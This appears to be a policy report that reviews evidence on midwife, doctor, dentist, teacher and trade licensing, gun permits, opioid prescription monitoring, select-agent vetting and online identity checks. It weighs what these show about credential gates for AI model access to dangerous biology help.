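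The gains were clearest in cities, where officials reportedly enforced the laws more strictly, and in states with large Black populations, where more families relied on midwives. States with smaller Black populations showed no gain. Using less complete records that separate deaths by race, Anderson and colleagues estimated that deaths fell by 5.4% among non-white mothers and 1.5% among white mothers, but either result could have been due to chance. The evidence on infants was also weaker. Infant deaths fell by about 2.6%, but states were trying many other ways to save infants in those years.

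Doctors campaigned for these laws. They blamed midwives for puerperal fever despite evidence that their own patients died more often, and some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. This fits Milton Friedman's view that professions use licensing to limit competition. The laws still saved lives, so an entry rule can be useful even when insiders want it.

### Doctors in the early twentieth century

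Law and Kim (2005) studied the rules for doctors in roughly the same period. They scored each state from 0 to 7, with one point for each requirement it had adopted, such as a licensing board, an examination, a four-year medical degree or two years of college before medical school. They compared these scores with death rates between 1900 and 1930, using one year of data from each decade.

States that raised their scores had fewer infant deaths and fewer deaths from childbirth and appendicitis. They had no fewer deaths from cancer, which even the best doctors of the time could do little about. The appendicitis result is the most persuasive, because the disease strikes roughly at random and a patient's survival depended heavily on the surgeon. But deaths from diabetes did not fall in states with stricter rules, even after insulin gave doctors an effective treatment in 1922.

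Law and Kim's estimate for childbirth is less convincing. Each extra requirement for doctors was associated with about one fewer maternal death per 1,000 births, more than twice the effect that Anderson and colleagues found from requiring midwives to be licensed. Doctors attended most births by 1930, so their training could have mattered more, but the effect is large for a requirement like a compulsory internship. Anderson and colleagues point out that Law and Kim had data on maternal deaths for only 1920 and 1930, so they could not rule out that other changes in the same states caused the decline.

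Law and Kim also found that requirements for college study and a four-year medical degree reduced the number of doctors, but that doctors in stricter states were not better paid between 1929 and 1932. This counts against the view that licensing doctors served mainly to raise their incomes, although the start of the Great Depression is a poor time to test it.

Appeals-court malpractice cases increased as licensing rules for doctors got stricter. Law and Kim suggest that licensing defined a normal standard of care, which made it easier for patients to prove that a doctor had fallen below it. The increase in cases therefore may not mean that doctors got worse. AI companies would face the same problem in counting reports of misuse or accidents, because a programme that asks its users to report more incidents will appear to have more of them.

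### Tougher rules for people who already have training

Most modern licensing debates are about whether an established profession should have stricter rules. One of the best-known tests is a study of dentistry, *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000), which used the dental records of young people joining the US Air Force. The recruits came from all over the country, and their teeth reflected years of care or neglect in the states where they grew up.

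NBER's *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* describes how Kleiner and Kudrle sorted states by how hard it was to become a dentist there. In the strictest states, fewer than 80% of candidates passed the licensing exam, and dentists licensed elsewhere faced obstacles to practising. In the most relaxed states, more than 90% passed, and dentists could use a licence from another state.

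Recruits from strict states had no better teeth than recruits from relaxed ones, but basic dental services cost more in strict states. An earlier paper, *Do Tougher Licensing Provisions Limit Occupational Entry?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 1992), found that high failure rates deterred people from becoming dentists. Dentists in strict states may have done better work while fewer families could afford to see them. The two effects would then cancel out for public health, so the recruits' teeth do not settle whether harder examinations produce more careful dentists. States also differ in diet and income, which researchers can only partly allow for, and recruits, as young adults, have had little of the difficult treatment in which a dentist's skill matters most.

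Other evidence comes from relaxing licensing rules instead of tightening them. Many states have let nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and do some of the same work as doctors, practise with less supervision. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier et al., 2016) compared states that let these nurses prescribe controlled drugs with states where only doctors could. The restrictions raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3–16% but had no detectable effect on infant deaths or doctors' malpractice insurance premiums. However, routine check-ups seldom determine whether a baby lives, so ordinary care could get worse without a detectable change in infant deaths.

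Research on nurse-midwives suggests the same. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which rules requiring a doctor's supervision made no difference to birth weight, length of pregnancy or injuries during birth, but did increase the number of caesareans.

Allowing practitioners with less training to work has also gone reasonably well. Kiser studied states that began licensing midwives who are not nurses, using US birth records from 1989 to 2021. Home births rose by 20–30%, and Kiser found little evidence of any change in the health of mothers or babies. Those who used the new option were mostly women with low-risk pregnancies, university-educated mothers and people paying for themselves, so we can learn little from this result about what would happen if midwives without nursing degrees took on the riskiest births. Licensing in these states also gave families more choice, unlike licensing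 in 1910, which restricted people who had been free to work without a licence.

American states gradually raised the education needed for an accounting licence from 120 to 150 hours of university credit, in effect from four years of study to five. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) compared people who qualified before and after each state's change. Fewer people entered the profession under the new rule, and the drop included both strong and weak candidates. Those who qualified under it did no better in their careers than those who qualified under the old one. Career success is an indirect measure of quality, since an accountant can win promotion without being good at spotting fraud, but if the extra year of study had improved skill, it should have helped careers at least a little.

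These rules made people pay for more training, but the extra training mostly had no visible effect on the measured outcomes. It is hard to know whether the rules prevented a few very bad mistakes, because none of those outcomes would reliably reveal such mistakes.

### Averages and the worst practitioners

Most US states came to require new teachers to pass a standard test. *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2008) found that the tests raised teachers' pay without improving their educational backgrounds. A test can keep out weak candidates, but the time and money it takes may also put off able people who have other careers open to them.

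Licensing can exclude weak candidates and deter strong ones without changing average quality. Suppose 100 people want to teach, and their ability averages 50 on some scale. A test excludes the five weakest, who each score 20 on that scale, and its cost drives away the five strongest, who each score 80. The average is still 50, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the test had no effect. But children would no longer be taught by any of the five weakest or five strongest candidates.

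In *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020) studied the whole range of teacher quality between 1991 and 2007, when some states tightened their licensing rules for teachers and others loosened them. Stricter rules, especially those requiring more academic coursework, raised quality at the bottom of the range among secondary-school teachers. They found no significant drop in quality in poor districts or those with many minority pupils, where a shortage of applicants might have done the most damage.

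Both papers judged teachers largely by where they had studied, which is an imperfect measure of how well they teach. Still, the least competent people probably cause a large share of accidents, so the bottom of the range matters more than the average for preventing them. The finding by Larsen and colleagues is therefore a better guide to accidental harm than the average in Angrist and Guryan's study, although neither study measured harm.

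### Verified licences on an online platform

Few studies come as close to an online credential gate as *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024). It uses records of individual transactions from a large American website where people find painters, plumbers, electricians and others to work on their homes. A customer describes a job, professionals offer to do it at a price, and the customer sees each professional's reviews. Professionals can also submit a licence, which the platform checks and then displays.

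Farronato and colleagues first asked whether customers cared about licences. The platform takes time to check a licence, so a professional may bid for several jobs before the verified licence appears on the site and for several more afterwards, with the same skills throughout. If customers valued the check, they should have started hiring that person more often once they could see it. Comparing the same person's bids before and after avoids the problem that licence holders may also write better offers or have more experience than unlicensed professionals.

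Customers responded much more to reviews than to verified licences. Farronato and colleagues found the same pattern when they surveyed consumers outside the platform. Perhaps customers assumed that everyone on the site had whatever licence the law required, so they learned nothing new from seeing that a licence had been verified. Or they may have considered other people's experience of a plumber better evidence than an exam the plumber had passed years before.

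Some evidence suggests that a licence mattered less to customers when they had reviews to go on. Similarly, an AI company can examine the record of a biologist who has used a model responsibly for two years, but a new applicant has no such record. A credential could therefore help most when the company first decides whether to grant someone access, and matter less as that person builds up a record.

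Farronato and colleagues then asked whether strict licensing laws improved the service. States set different requirements for the same trade, and each state is strict about some trades and relaxed about others. Where requirements were stricter, fewer professionals competed for each job and prices were higher. Customers were no more satisfied, judging by their ratings and whether they used the platform again. Demand also did not rise, though it should have if the rules had made people more confident.

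*Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?* supports the finding about competition. It covers 21 million observations from a large home-services marketplace that sells customers' requests to professionals as leads. Professionals accepted 25% fewer leads where the law required a licence. The paper measured whether customers could find someone to do the work, not how good the work was.

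Customer ratings are weak evidence of safety. Customers can see whether the paint is even and whether the plumber came on time, but they cannot see a badly connected wire behind the wall. If the wire starts a fire three years later, the electrician will already have received a five-star rating. Electricians are licensed largely to prevent such hidden faults, and ratings would miss nearly all of them. The lack of any gain in ratings is much more convincing for painting, where customers can judge the result themselves.

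The customers in this market also faced a different decision from an AI company's. They were hiring someone, and they ignored verified licences because reviews and prices gave them better information. An AI company deciding whether to trust a stranger may have very little information, so the experiment does not show that a verified credential is worthless to it. The results on stricter laws apply more easily to AI companies. They suggest that once a platform has other ways to judge people, raising the formal entry requirement may increase costs without visible improvement.

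### Where the gains appear

The findings of the main studies only partly fit the plausible theory that licensing works best where mistakes are serious, buyers cannot judge the work, and many practitioners start with little skill.

| Rule | Worst likely harm | Could buyers judge the work? | Standard before the rule | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First licences for midwives | Death | Poorly | No required training | Maternal deaths fell by 7–8% |
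| Stricter requirements for doctors, 1900–1930 | Death | Poorly | Uneven | Fewer deaths from some causes, on weaker evidence |
| Tougher dental licensing | Pain, lost teeth | Partly | High | No gain in recruits' teeth |
| Limits on prescribing by nurse practitioners | Death | Poorly | High | No effect on infant deaths |
| Fifth year of study for accountants | Financial loss | Poorly | High | No gain in careers |
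| Tests and coursework for teachers | Poor education | Partly | Fairly high | No gain on average; some at the bottom |
| Stricter rules for home repairs | Injury, fire | Well for some jobs, poorly for others | Varied | No gain in customer satisfaction |

Whether licensing reduces harm seems to depend most on how well trained practitioners were before the rule. Patients are poor judges of both midwives and nurse practitioners, and both can make fatal mistakes, but only the midwifery laws produced a clear gain. Before those laws, many midwives had no training and some could not write their own names, so teaching them something as basic as handwashing could save many lives. Nurse practitioners already had years of training, so further restrictions on them may not save any.

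But there is little evidence for this pattern. Both studies that found health gains cover the United States before 1940, when people died of infections that antibiotics can now treat. They are also the studies that measured death rates at a time when the work of one doctor or midwife could change them. Modern researchers may have missed gains because their outcome measures were too crude. Anderson and colleagues themselves say it is still unclear whether licensing doctors and dentists improves health.

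Child care is a partial exception, because modern rules appear to have raised quality there. Anderson and colleagues describe research by Hotz and Xiao, who found that state rules reduced the number of child-care centres but improved the service at those that remained.

Counting studies makes licensing look worse. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) reports that the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, reviewed 19 studies. Three found that licensing helped consumers, four found that it harmed them, and twelve were unclear, mixed or neutral. This is a reason not to assume that licences work. But counting gives a small survey of opticians' customers the same weight as forty years of death records, and it treats a study that could not detect an effect as evidence that there was none.

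### What this implies for accidents with AI help

A novice who follows an AI model's instructions into laboratory work beyond their skill most closely resembles an untrained midwife. If the midwifery evidence carries over at all, a short course in laboratory safety and some supervised practice would prevent many mistakes, and a doctorate would give the same protection at greater expense.

The research on dentists and accountants is a closer match for applicants from established laboratories, who have usually already had safety training and work under supervision. Requiring another certificate would probably take up their time and achieve little, unless it taught something specific to AI, such as how to spot a wrong dose or temperature in a model's confident-sounding answer.

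An AI company that requires credentials may also check the wrong person. Accidents happen in the laboratory, but the person using the model may work elsewhere. The vaccine start-up's software engineer, for example, never touches a virus, so testing the engineer's knowledge of biosafety would do little to prevent a spill. The company would do better to ask whether the people who carry out the experiments are properly trained, or to leave that question to whoever inspects the laboratory.

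How well the evidence supports a credential requirement also depends on what the requirement replaces. Anthropic had blocked help with nearly all advanced biology for everyone, so letting verified biologists back in relaxed the rules, as states did when they gave nurse practitioners more freedom. The research on relaxed rules is mildly encouraging, since studies have found no measurable harm from giving trained people more freedom. It gives much less support for requiring credentials for help that everyone can already get.

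The studies measured common events or average quality, while the greatest fear about AI and biology is one very rare catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 projects a year use an advanced model and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of accidentally starting a serious epidemic. That would mean one such epidemic every ten years on average. A training requirement that halved the risk would be an enormous success, but its effect would be almost impossible to detect. It would raise the chance of a decade with no such epidemic from 37% to 61%, so regulators could learn very little from one quiet decade about whether the requirement worked.

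Anderson and colleagues could measure the effect of midwives' licences because maternal deaths were common, at more than six per 1,000 births. Pandemics are too rare for a similar study of AI access. The lack of measured gains in the licensing research is therefore weak evidence that a credential requirement would fail to prevent a catastrophe. None of these studies measured deliberate misuse by licence holders, which needs different evidence.

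AI companies could learn more from smaller failures than from epidemics, because infected laboratory workers, spills, broken containment and experiments that grow a more dangerous organism than planned are far more common. A company could admit some low-risk groups after a short safety course and others under its existing rules, then compare how often these failures happen. The comparison would depend on honest reporting, so the company should avoid cutting off access for everyone who admits to a spill.

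## Do permits and background checks stop deliberate harm?

Laws requiring a permit to buy a gun have probably prevented some murders. Studies of background checks without permits contradict each other more, and nobody can measure whether vetting scientists has stopped a biological attack. All these rules resemble a credential gate for AI more than the licensing of dentists or teachers does, because legislators wrote them to keep dangerous things from people who would misuse them.

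### Permits to buy a gun

American law bars certain people from buying guns, including people convicted of serious crimes or domestic violence. Licensed dealers must check each buyer against official records, but federal law exempts private sellers. Surveys suggest that 28–43% of guns come from sources other than licensed dealers, as Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues (2026) note in *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*. Some states have therefore extended the check to every sale. Others have a permit-to-purchase law, which requires buyers to apply first to a government authority, such as the local police. The authority examines the application and starts the background check itself.

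Connecticut introduced such a law for handguns in 1995, and Missouri repealed one in 2007. To measure the effect, researchers had to estimate how many murders each state would have had without the change. No single neighbour had the same history of violence, so they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of states that did not change their laws.

In an invented example, a weighted average of two other states' gun murder rates, 60% from one and 40% from the other, closely matches Connecticut's rate for the ten years before the law. Afterwards the average is 5.0 gun murders per 100,000 people and Connecticut's rate is 3.6, so researchers credit the law with a 28% reduction. They then repeat the comparison for each of the other states, as if that state had passed the law. If gaps that large often appear in states that didn't pass it, Connecticut's may be due to chance.

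*Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 studies that used this method. The first of them to examine Connecticut's permits used data up to 2005 and estimated that the permits cut gun homicides by 40%. *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide* (McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues) extended the data to 2017 and estimated a 27.8% cut.

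McCourt and colleagues estimated that gun homicides in Missouri rose by 47.3% after the repeal. But homicides without guns also rose, by 18.1%, and easier gun buying probably didn't cause that increase. Something else was probably making Missouri more violent. If it raised gun homicides by the same proportion, the repeal would account for an increase of about 25%, roughly half the original estimate.

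Both states also changed other gun laws. From 1999, Connecticut let the authorities seize guns from people they considered a threat, and Missouri twice lowered the age at which people could carry a concealed gun. A synthetic control isolates the effect of one law only if no other gun law changes during the study. Some of the benefit attributed to Connecticut's permits may therefore come from the seizures, and some of the harm attributed to Missouri's repeal may come from the changes to its carrying rules.

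Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, compared 48 states between 1976 and 2022, during which time seven began requiring permits for all guns. Permit requirements were associated with an 18.3% lower rate of gun homicide, though the range of uncertainty was wide (1.9% to 32%). There was no clear change in other homicides. Siegel acknowledges that states may have adopted permits when gun homicides were already falling, which would make the laws look more effective than they were.

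In January, the research organisation RAND (2026) published the last planned edition of its review of American gun laws, based on 207 studies. RAND is now more confident that permits may reduce homicides. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND's rating is still only "limited evidence". RAND's Andrew Morral told Arnold Ventures, which funds the project, that this is the lowest grade above "inconclusive".

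RAND gives the same rating to the claim that permits reduce mass shootings. Before the 2024 edition, it had not rated the evidence even that highly, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence. Mass shootings are the gun crime most like the attacks that AI companies fear, because the killer often plans ahead and wants many victims. But they are rare, which makes it hard to detect the effect of any law.

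### What a permit adds to a background check

In 1991 California extended background checks to private gun sales and banned people convicted of violent misdemeanours from buying guns. A synthetic-control study that Degli Esposti and colleagues review found no significant change in gun homicides or suicides through 2000.

Charbonneau and colleagues looked for an effect on gun robberies and assaults, which are much more common than murders, in five states that had extended checks to private sales since 2013: Colorado, Delaware, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. On average, these states had 0.5 more gun robberies per 100,000 people than their synthetic controls. The true difference could plausibly range from 9.7 fewer to 8.4 more, so the result is compatible with a useful reduction as well as with none.

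There are good reasons to expect that requiring a background check on every gun sale will have little effect on crime. In a 2019 survey, 22% of gun owners in states with this requirement had got their latest gun without a check. Opponents in Washington held an "I will not comply" rally when the state's law came in, and many county law-enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce their state's law. People who are banned from buying a gun can also steal one or have a friend with a clean record, known as a straw buyer, buy it for them. And some people who pass the check later commit crimes. Studies of individuals suggest that refusing a sale to someone who really is dangerous works, but too few dangerous people are refused for the crime figures to change.

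RAND is more favourable to background checks. Napoletano reports that it found "moderate" evidence that dealers' checks reduce gun homicides and that extending checks to private sales reduces homicides overall. Both ratings are one grade higher than the rating for permits, but they describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, and few states have changed their permit laws. RAND's review also stops at the end of 2024, so it does not include the five-state study. Permits have larger estimated effects than checks, but those estimates depend on very few states and do not justify concluding that permits work and checks do nothing.

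Siegel suggests two reasons why permits might do more. Applicants usually have to appear in person at a law-enforcement agency, which probably discourages straw buyers. The agency also searches state records, which include stalking offences, restraining orders and violent misdemeanours that a federal check can miss.

Delay may be another reason. A permit takes time to get, and RAND rates the evidence that waiting periods reduce homicides as moderate. A week's wait can save a life when an enraged person wants a gun, but it would make little difference to someone who plans to spend months growing a virus.

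An AI company could copy part of this process by checking identity live, which is a weak version of a visit to the police station. But it cannot search police records by itself. At present, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly ask organisations to confirm that they run background checks on their own staff. A biologist whom Anthropic rejects can also apply to OpenAI immediately, whereas every law-abiding gun seller in the state would refuse a buyer without a permit.

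A record check would catch only people who had already done something that left a record, no matter who ran the check. It might exclude a man convicted of threatening colleagues, but it would admit nearly all working scientists, including any who were planning their first crime.

### Licensed doctors and the opioid supply

The American doctors who prescribed opioids, strong painkillers such as oxycodone, had medical degrees, state licences and registrations with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration, which is more than any AI company asks for. Yet between 1999 and 2010, opioid prescriptions and deaths from opioid poisoning both roughly quadrupled, as the economists Carey and Buchmueller (2016) noted in an early presentation of their research. Many of the opioids sold on the street came from legitimate prescriptions by well-meaning doctors. Some other doctors knowingly supplied drugs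 for misuse, and a few traded narcotics for sex.

A patient could fool well-meaning doctors because each doctor saw only part of what the patient was doing. Someone could visit five doctors in a month, describe the same back pain to each, and leave with five prescriptions that each looked reasonable. States responded with prescription drug monitoring programmes, databases that show a patient's opioid prescriptions from every doctor. At first most states let doctors decide whether to check them, and only a small share did, according to NBER's *Do Drug Monitoring Programs Reduce the Misuse of Opioids?* Some states later required doctors to check the database in certain circumstances.

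Because of that change, *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) could compare a requirement to check patients' prescription histories with the option to do so. It used 2007 to 2013 records from Medicare, the federal health insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Its measures of likely misuse included overlapping prescriptions and the use of five or more doctors or pharmacies. The evidence on opioid quantities came from ten states that required the check, including Kentucky, Ohio and New York.

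Laws that required doctors to check a prescription database reduced misuse significantly, while databases without that requirement had no effect. The requirement also worked better when it applied in a broad range of circumstances than when doctors had to check only if they were suspicious. That makes sense, because the patients who most needed checking had often avoided arousing suspicion.

Doctors in all these states needed a licence, so licensing cannot explain the difference. The database brought no benefit in states where doctors could choose when to use it. But a duty to check it mainly corrects carelessness. A doctor who sells prescriptions can open the record, see that the patient has four other suppliers, and sign anyway. The research also covers few young adults, who may get drugs in other ways.

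*Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs*, published by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, raises a more serious objection. It estimates that monitoring cut the distribution of prescription opioids by 7.7% but increased total opioid overdose deaths by 17.5%, because users turned to the black market. Heroin and then illicit fentanyl were spreading in the same period for other reasons, so monitoring may not have caused all of that increase. Still, the study measured deaths, and a fall in suspicious prescriptions does little good if patients die from stronger drugs instead.

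AI companies are now in roughly the position those doctors were in before the databases, because each sees only its own conversations. A user could ask one company's model about growing a virus and another's about making it airborne. The exclusion lists that Feldman and colleagues propose would share the names of people a company had already caught. A true equivalent of prescription monitoring would have to share users' questions before anyone suspected them of anything. This would be much better than exclusion lists for spotting a project split between companies, but a drug company with unpublished research would find it much harder to accept.

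The finding about suspicion is easier to apply. An organisation with access could have someone read a sample of every member's requests each month, including the director's, instead of waiting for a complaint. In the five-person vaccine start-up, the founder should not be the only reader.

### Who may handle dangerous pathogens

The United States already has something close to a credential requirement for working with dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess, use or transfer "select agents", which are listed viruses, bacteria and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the agriculture department run the program. Laboratories must register, and each person needs approval before getting access to an agent.

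Approval depends on a security risk assessment, which the programme's archived guide, *Security Risk Assessments*, describes as an electronic records check by the FBI. The check does not test whether an applicant can handle a virus safely. Federal law excludes people who:

- have been convicted of, or are under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or are fugitives from justice;
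- use illegal drugs, or have been committed to a mental institution;
- are in the country illegally, or are citizens of a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents;
- left the armed forces with a dishonourable discharge.

The government can also refuse anyone it reasonably suspects of terrorism or of acting for a foreign power. Approval lasts up to three years.

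Much of this list resembles the one for guns and has the same weakness, since a scientist with a clean past will pass. The nationality rule is as crude as the White House's June ban on foreigners using Mythos 5. The power to act on suspicion is different because it lets the FBI use intelligence that no AI company has.

For the most dangerous agents, the rules go beyond the record check. A 2010 executive order (reproduced by CustomsMobile) directed officials to identify the agents with the "greatest risk of deliberate misuse", now called Tier 1. It also warned that oversight could discourage legitimate research. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must assess a scientist's suitability before giving access and keep assessing it afterwards. They must also have a procedure for staff to report worrying behaviour in themselves or their colleagues. These checks are meant to detect insiders whose circumstances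 or intentions have changed, a danger that became obvious after the FBI traced the 2001 anthrax letters to an army scientist.

The Federal Select Agent Program refused access to 18 people in 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). According to the programme's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* (2025), laboratories reported a small number of incidents, none of which posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. In 2025 the programme issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days.

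These figures show that the programme is active, but nobody can tell from them how many attacks it has prevented. Some of the 18 may have been harmless people with an old conviction. Someone planning an attack might never apply, because they expect to fail or already have another source. Researchers also have no comparison group, since the rules took effect across the whole country. Attacks with stolen pathogens, as with laboratory epidemics, are so rare that a decade without one doesn't prove much.

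The programme also has safeguards inside the laboratory. Staff keep agents behind locked doors, record what they hold, and need official approval before they send any to another institution. Even so, a pathogen is harder to guard than a gun, because a stolen gun leaves the inventory one short, whereas a scientist can take a drop too small for anyone to notice and grow more at home.

These rules apply to possession of the agent, so the vaccine start-up's engineer could study a select agent's published genome on a laptop without anyone's approval. An AI company might still find the programme useful as evidence. A virologist with current approval works at a registered laboratory and has passed an FBI check within the past three years, and a company would struggle to confirm the check on its own. Requiring approval for AI access would be a mistake, though, because most biologists have never needed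 it.

### Boards that leave dangerous practitioners licensed

An AI company that accepts a professional licence relies on somebody else to cancel the licence if its holder turns out to be dangerous. In American medicine, state licensing boards do this. The law professor Allensworth has identified 1,790 such boards across all professions, and only they can remove someone from a profession.

In *The Fallen Professional*, an extract from the 2025 book *The Licensing Racket*, Allensworth calls licensing boards' record on curbing harm "profoundly disappointing" and describes them as staffed mainly by volunteers from the industries they regulate. Outside law, the members have no background in judging cases, yet these doctors, nurses and engineers decide whether to end the career of someone much like themselves.

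Vanderbilt Law School, where Allensworth teaches, says in its summary of the book that boards have few resources and make only limited efforts to discover misconduct. When a case reaches them, they have too little information and tend to follow their instincts, which often favour a colleague in trouble. As a result, they frequently protect "manifestly dangerous and incompetent providers". Allensworth's examples include the Texas neurosurgeon known as Dr Death, who maimed patients, and the doctors who traded narcotics for sex.

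Shocking cases cannot show how often boards make the wrong decision, because a board that quietly removes a dangerous doctor gets no attention. But Allensworth's explanation does not depend on them. People asked to punish members of their own profession, in their spare time and on thin evidence, are likely to be lenient.

The research on whether licensing improves care is mostly about who gets into a profession. Licences can also be unreliable when boards rarely remove anyone, because a licence that was accurate when the board issued it may be badly out of date twenty years later. If an AI company looks up a doctor on the state register and finds an active licence, it learns that the doctor once qualified and that the board has not taken the licence away. The board may have received several complaints and given the doctor another chance.

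Schemes that rely on universities to vouch for their scientists could go wrong in the same way. A department head who hears that a successful professor has been asking an AI model odd questions may prefer to talk to the professor informally rather than report it, especially if the whole university could lose access as a result. The suitability rules for Tier 1 agents have this problem too, because they depend on scientists reporting their colleagues.

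AI companies can revoke someone's access much more easily than a licensing board can revoke a licence. They are less likely than fellow virologists to sympathise with a virologist, but they may hesitate to cut off a large drug company that pays them well. A company could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the decision to staff who have no responsibility for sales.

### What carries over to information

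These regimes test different things, and the evidence is stronger for some tests than for others.

| Test | Where it applies | Evidence that it stops deliberate misuse | How well it suits answers from an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Medical licence | Poor: licensed doctors supplied many of the misused opioids | Badly, because skill makes a malicious user more capable |
| Criminal record | Gun permits, FBI check for select agents | Some for guns; none measurable for pathogens | Partly: it would catch the few applicants with a relevant record |
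| Continuing conduct | Prescription monitoring, Tier 1 suitability rules | Good for prescriptions when somebody has to look; unmeasured for pathogens | Well for long projects, badly for a single dangerous answer |
| Physical custody | Locked laboratories, surrender of guns | Some for guns; unmeasured for pathogens | Well for the model, badly for its answers |

The evidence favours checks on continuing conduct, provided somebody does them routinely. Prescription monitoring reduced misuse only when licensed prescribers were required to check patients' records, not when they could decide for themselves whether to look. Its success also depended on pills running out, which information does not. A person who misuses pills has to return to a doctor, and each visit gives the doctor another chance to notice.

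Some AI help also requires the user to keep coming back. A person trying to grow a virus for the first time may need to ask dozens of questions about dead cells or mouldy samples. But a user who needs only one answer, such as the design of a more dangerous protein, may never have to return.

RAND found moderate evidence that banning gun possession for people under domestic-violence restraining orders reduces killings of partners. The evidence was stronger for laws that also required them to hand over guns they already had. An AI company has no similar way to take back answers it has already given, so it can keep control only of the model itself.

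Copying also weakens the record check that permits depend on. A straw buyer has to return to the shop for each gun and risks being caught each time. An approved scientist could pass one answer to any number of people who had never applied for access. For the most dangerous single answers, a company would therefore need to be nearly certain about every person it approved, and no permit system provides anything near that certainty. Gun permits are worthwhile if they prevent a fifth of gun homicides, but a check that stopped a fifth of the people seeking instructions for a pandemic virus would still let the other four-fifths obtain and share them.

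## Can credentials be verified online?

An AI company can check a Californian nurse's licence in about a minute. The California Board of Registered Nursing's *Operation Nightingale and the Fraudulent Nursing School Investigation* explains that the board posts disciplinary action on its public search page and in Nursys, a national database. Doctors appear in similar registers, but most research biologists don't, because nobody licenses them. To check a virologist, a company has to combine records from a university, an employer, some journals and perhaps a training provider, none of which keeps its records for this purpose.

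Marshall and colleagues want developers to give verified scientists access to a whole class of biology answers, but note that there is little guidance on such access. However, governments and genetic database operators have checked people online for years, and their failures show which parts of verification are hard.

A full check has six parts. The company must find out whether the person is real, whether the qualification is real, and whether it belongs to that person and is still current. It must also find out whether the person belongs to the organisation they name, and whether the same person will still be the one using the account later.

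### Is the person real?

Identity proofing, which checks that an online applicant is the real person they claim to be, is the best developed of the six checks. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US government's current standard, which is voluntary for companies.

Suppose the founder of the five-person vaccine start-up applies with a passport. The checker first collects enough details to single out one person. It then confirms that the passport is genuine and that its details match reliable records. Finally, it checks that the passport belongs to the founder, for instance by comparing a live picture of the founder's face with the passport photo.

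The standard defines three identity assurance levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What the check involves | What it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that the claimed person exists and gives some assurance that the applicant is that person; can be remote and automated | Automated mass sign-ups, invented identities, use of leaked personal details |
| 2 | More evidence, and stricter tests that it is genuine and belongs to the applicant; can still be remote and automated | Basic forgeries, stolen documents, attacks aimed at a particular person |
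| 3 | A session at a controlled site with a trained member of staff, who also records a biometric such as a fingerprint | Advanced forgeries and more skilled deception |

Level 2 is probably the most that an AI company can ask of ordinary applicants. Level 3 would require a virologist in Nairobi to find and travel to an approved site. Wybitul's proposed identity check, at under $2 a user, would almost certainly have to be automated, which rules out level 3.

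The quality of the documents also matters. The strongest evidence contains data that the issuer has digitally signed, like the data on a modern passport's chip, so a checker can detect any change to the data. A photograph of a paper document offers much less protection.

The best-known threat to remote checks is the deepfake, a convincing false image, video or voice made with AI. NIST added protections against deepfakes when it revised the standard in 2025. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, the FBI warned in December 2024 that more fraudsters were using AI-generated text, images, video and audio.

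Nobody knows how many fakes get past online identity checks. The firms that sell these checks can count only the fakes they catch, because a successful fake looks like an ordinary customer. A rise in detected deepfakes could mean that attackers are trying more often, that detection has improved, or both. An AI company should therefore ask its supplier for the results of tests with known fakes, in which the supplier can also count the fakes it missed.

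Even a perfect identity check would not establish whether the company should grant access, because the founder could pass at level 3 without knowing any biology. The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues explicitly exclude decisions about whether a person is suitable for a service or entitled to it.

### Is the qualification real?

The best way to check a doctorate is to ask the university that awarded it. Many universities will confirm a degree, and their records are much better evidence than a scanned certificate. Asking the university can expose a forged diploma, but it fails if the school is selling diplomas.

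Staff at accredited nursing schools in Florida sold diplomas and transcripts to people who had not done the training. The US health department's inspector general counted more than 7,600 fake diplomas and transcripts (HHS-OIG, *2023 Operation Nightingale Enforcement Action*, 2023). Buyers paid $15,000 on average, according to McKnight's, a news outlet for the care industry.

The fraud worked because each later check relied on an earlier one:

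1. The school certified that the buyer had completed the course.
2. The certificate entitled the buyer to sit the national nursing examination.
3. Buyers who passed could get a genuine licence from a state nursing board.
4. Employers hired them as qualified nurses.

An employer who looked up one of these nurses in a public register would have found a real licence. An agreement between states made the problem worse by letting nurses with a multistate licence work in other member states without applying again. By 2025 it covered 43 states.

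The examination was the one step that did not depend on the school's honesty. The school could not mark it, so even a buyer who knew no nursing had to get past it. McKnight's reports that about 2,400 buyers passed, which is less than a third of the number of fake documents sold. Some of the others may never have taken the examination, so it is unclear how many buyers it stopped.

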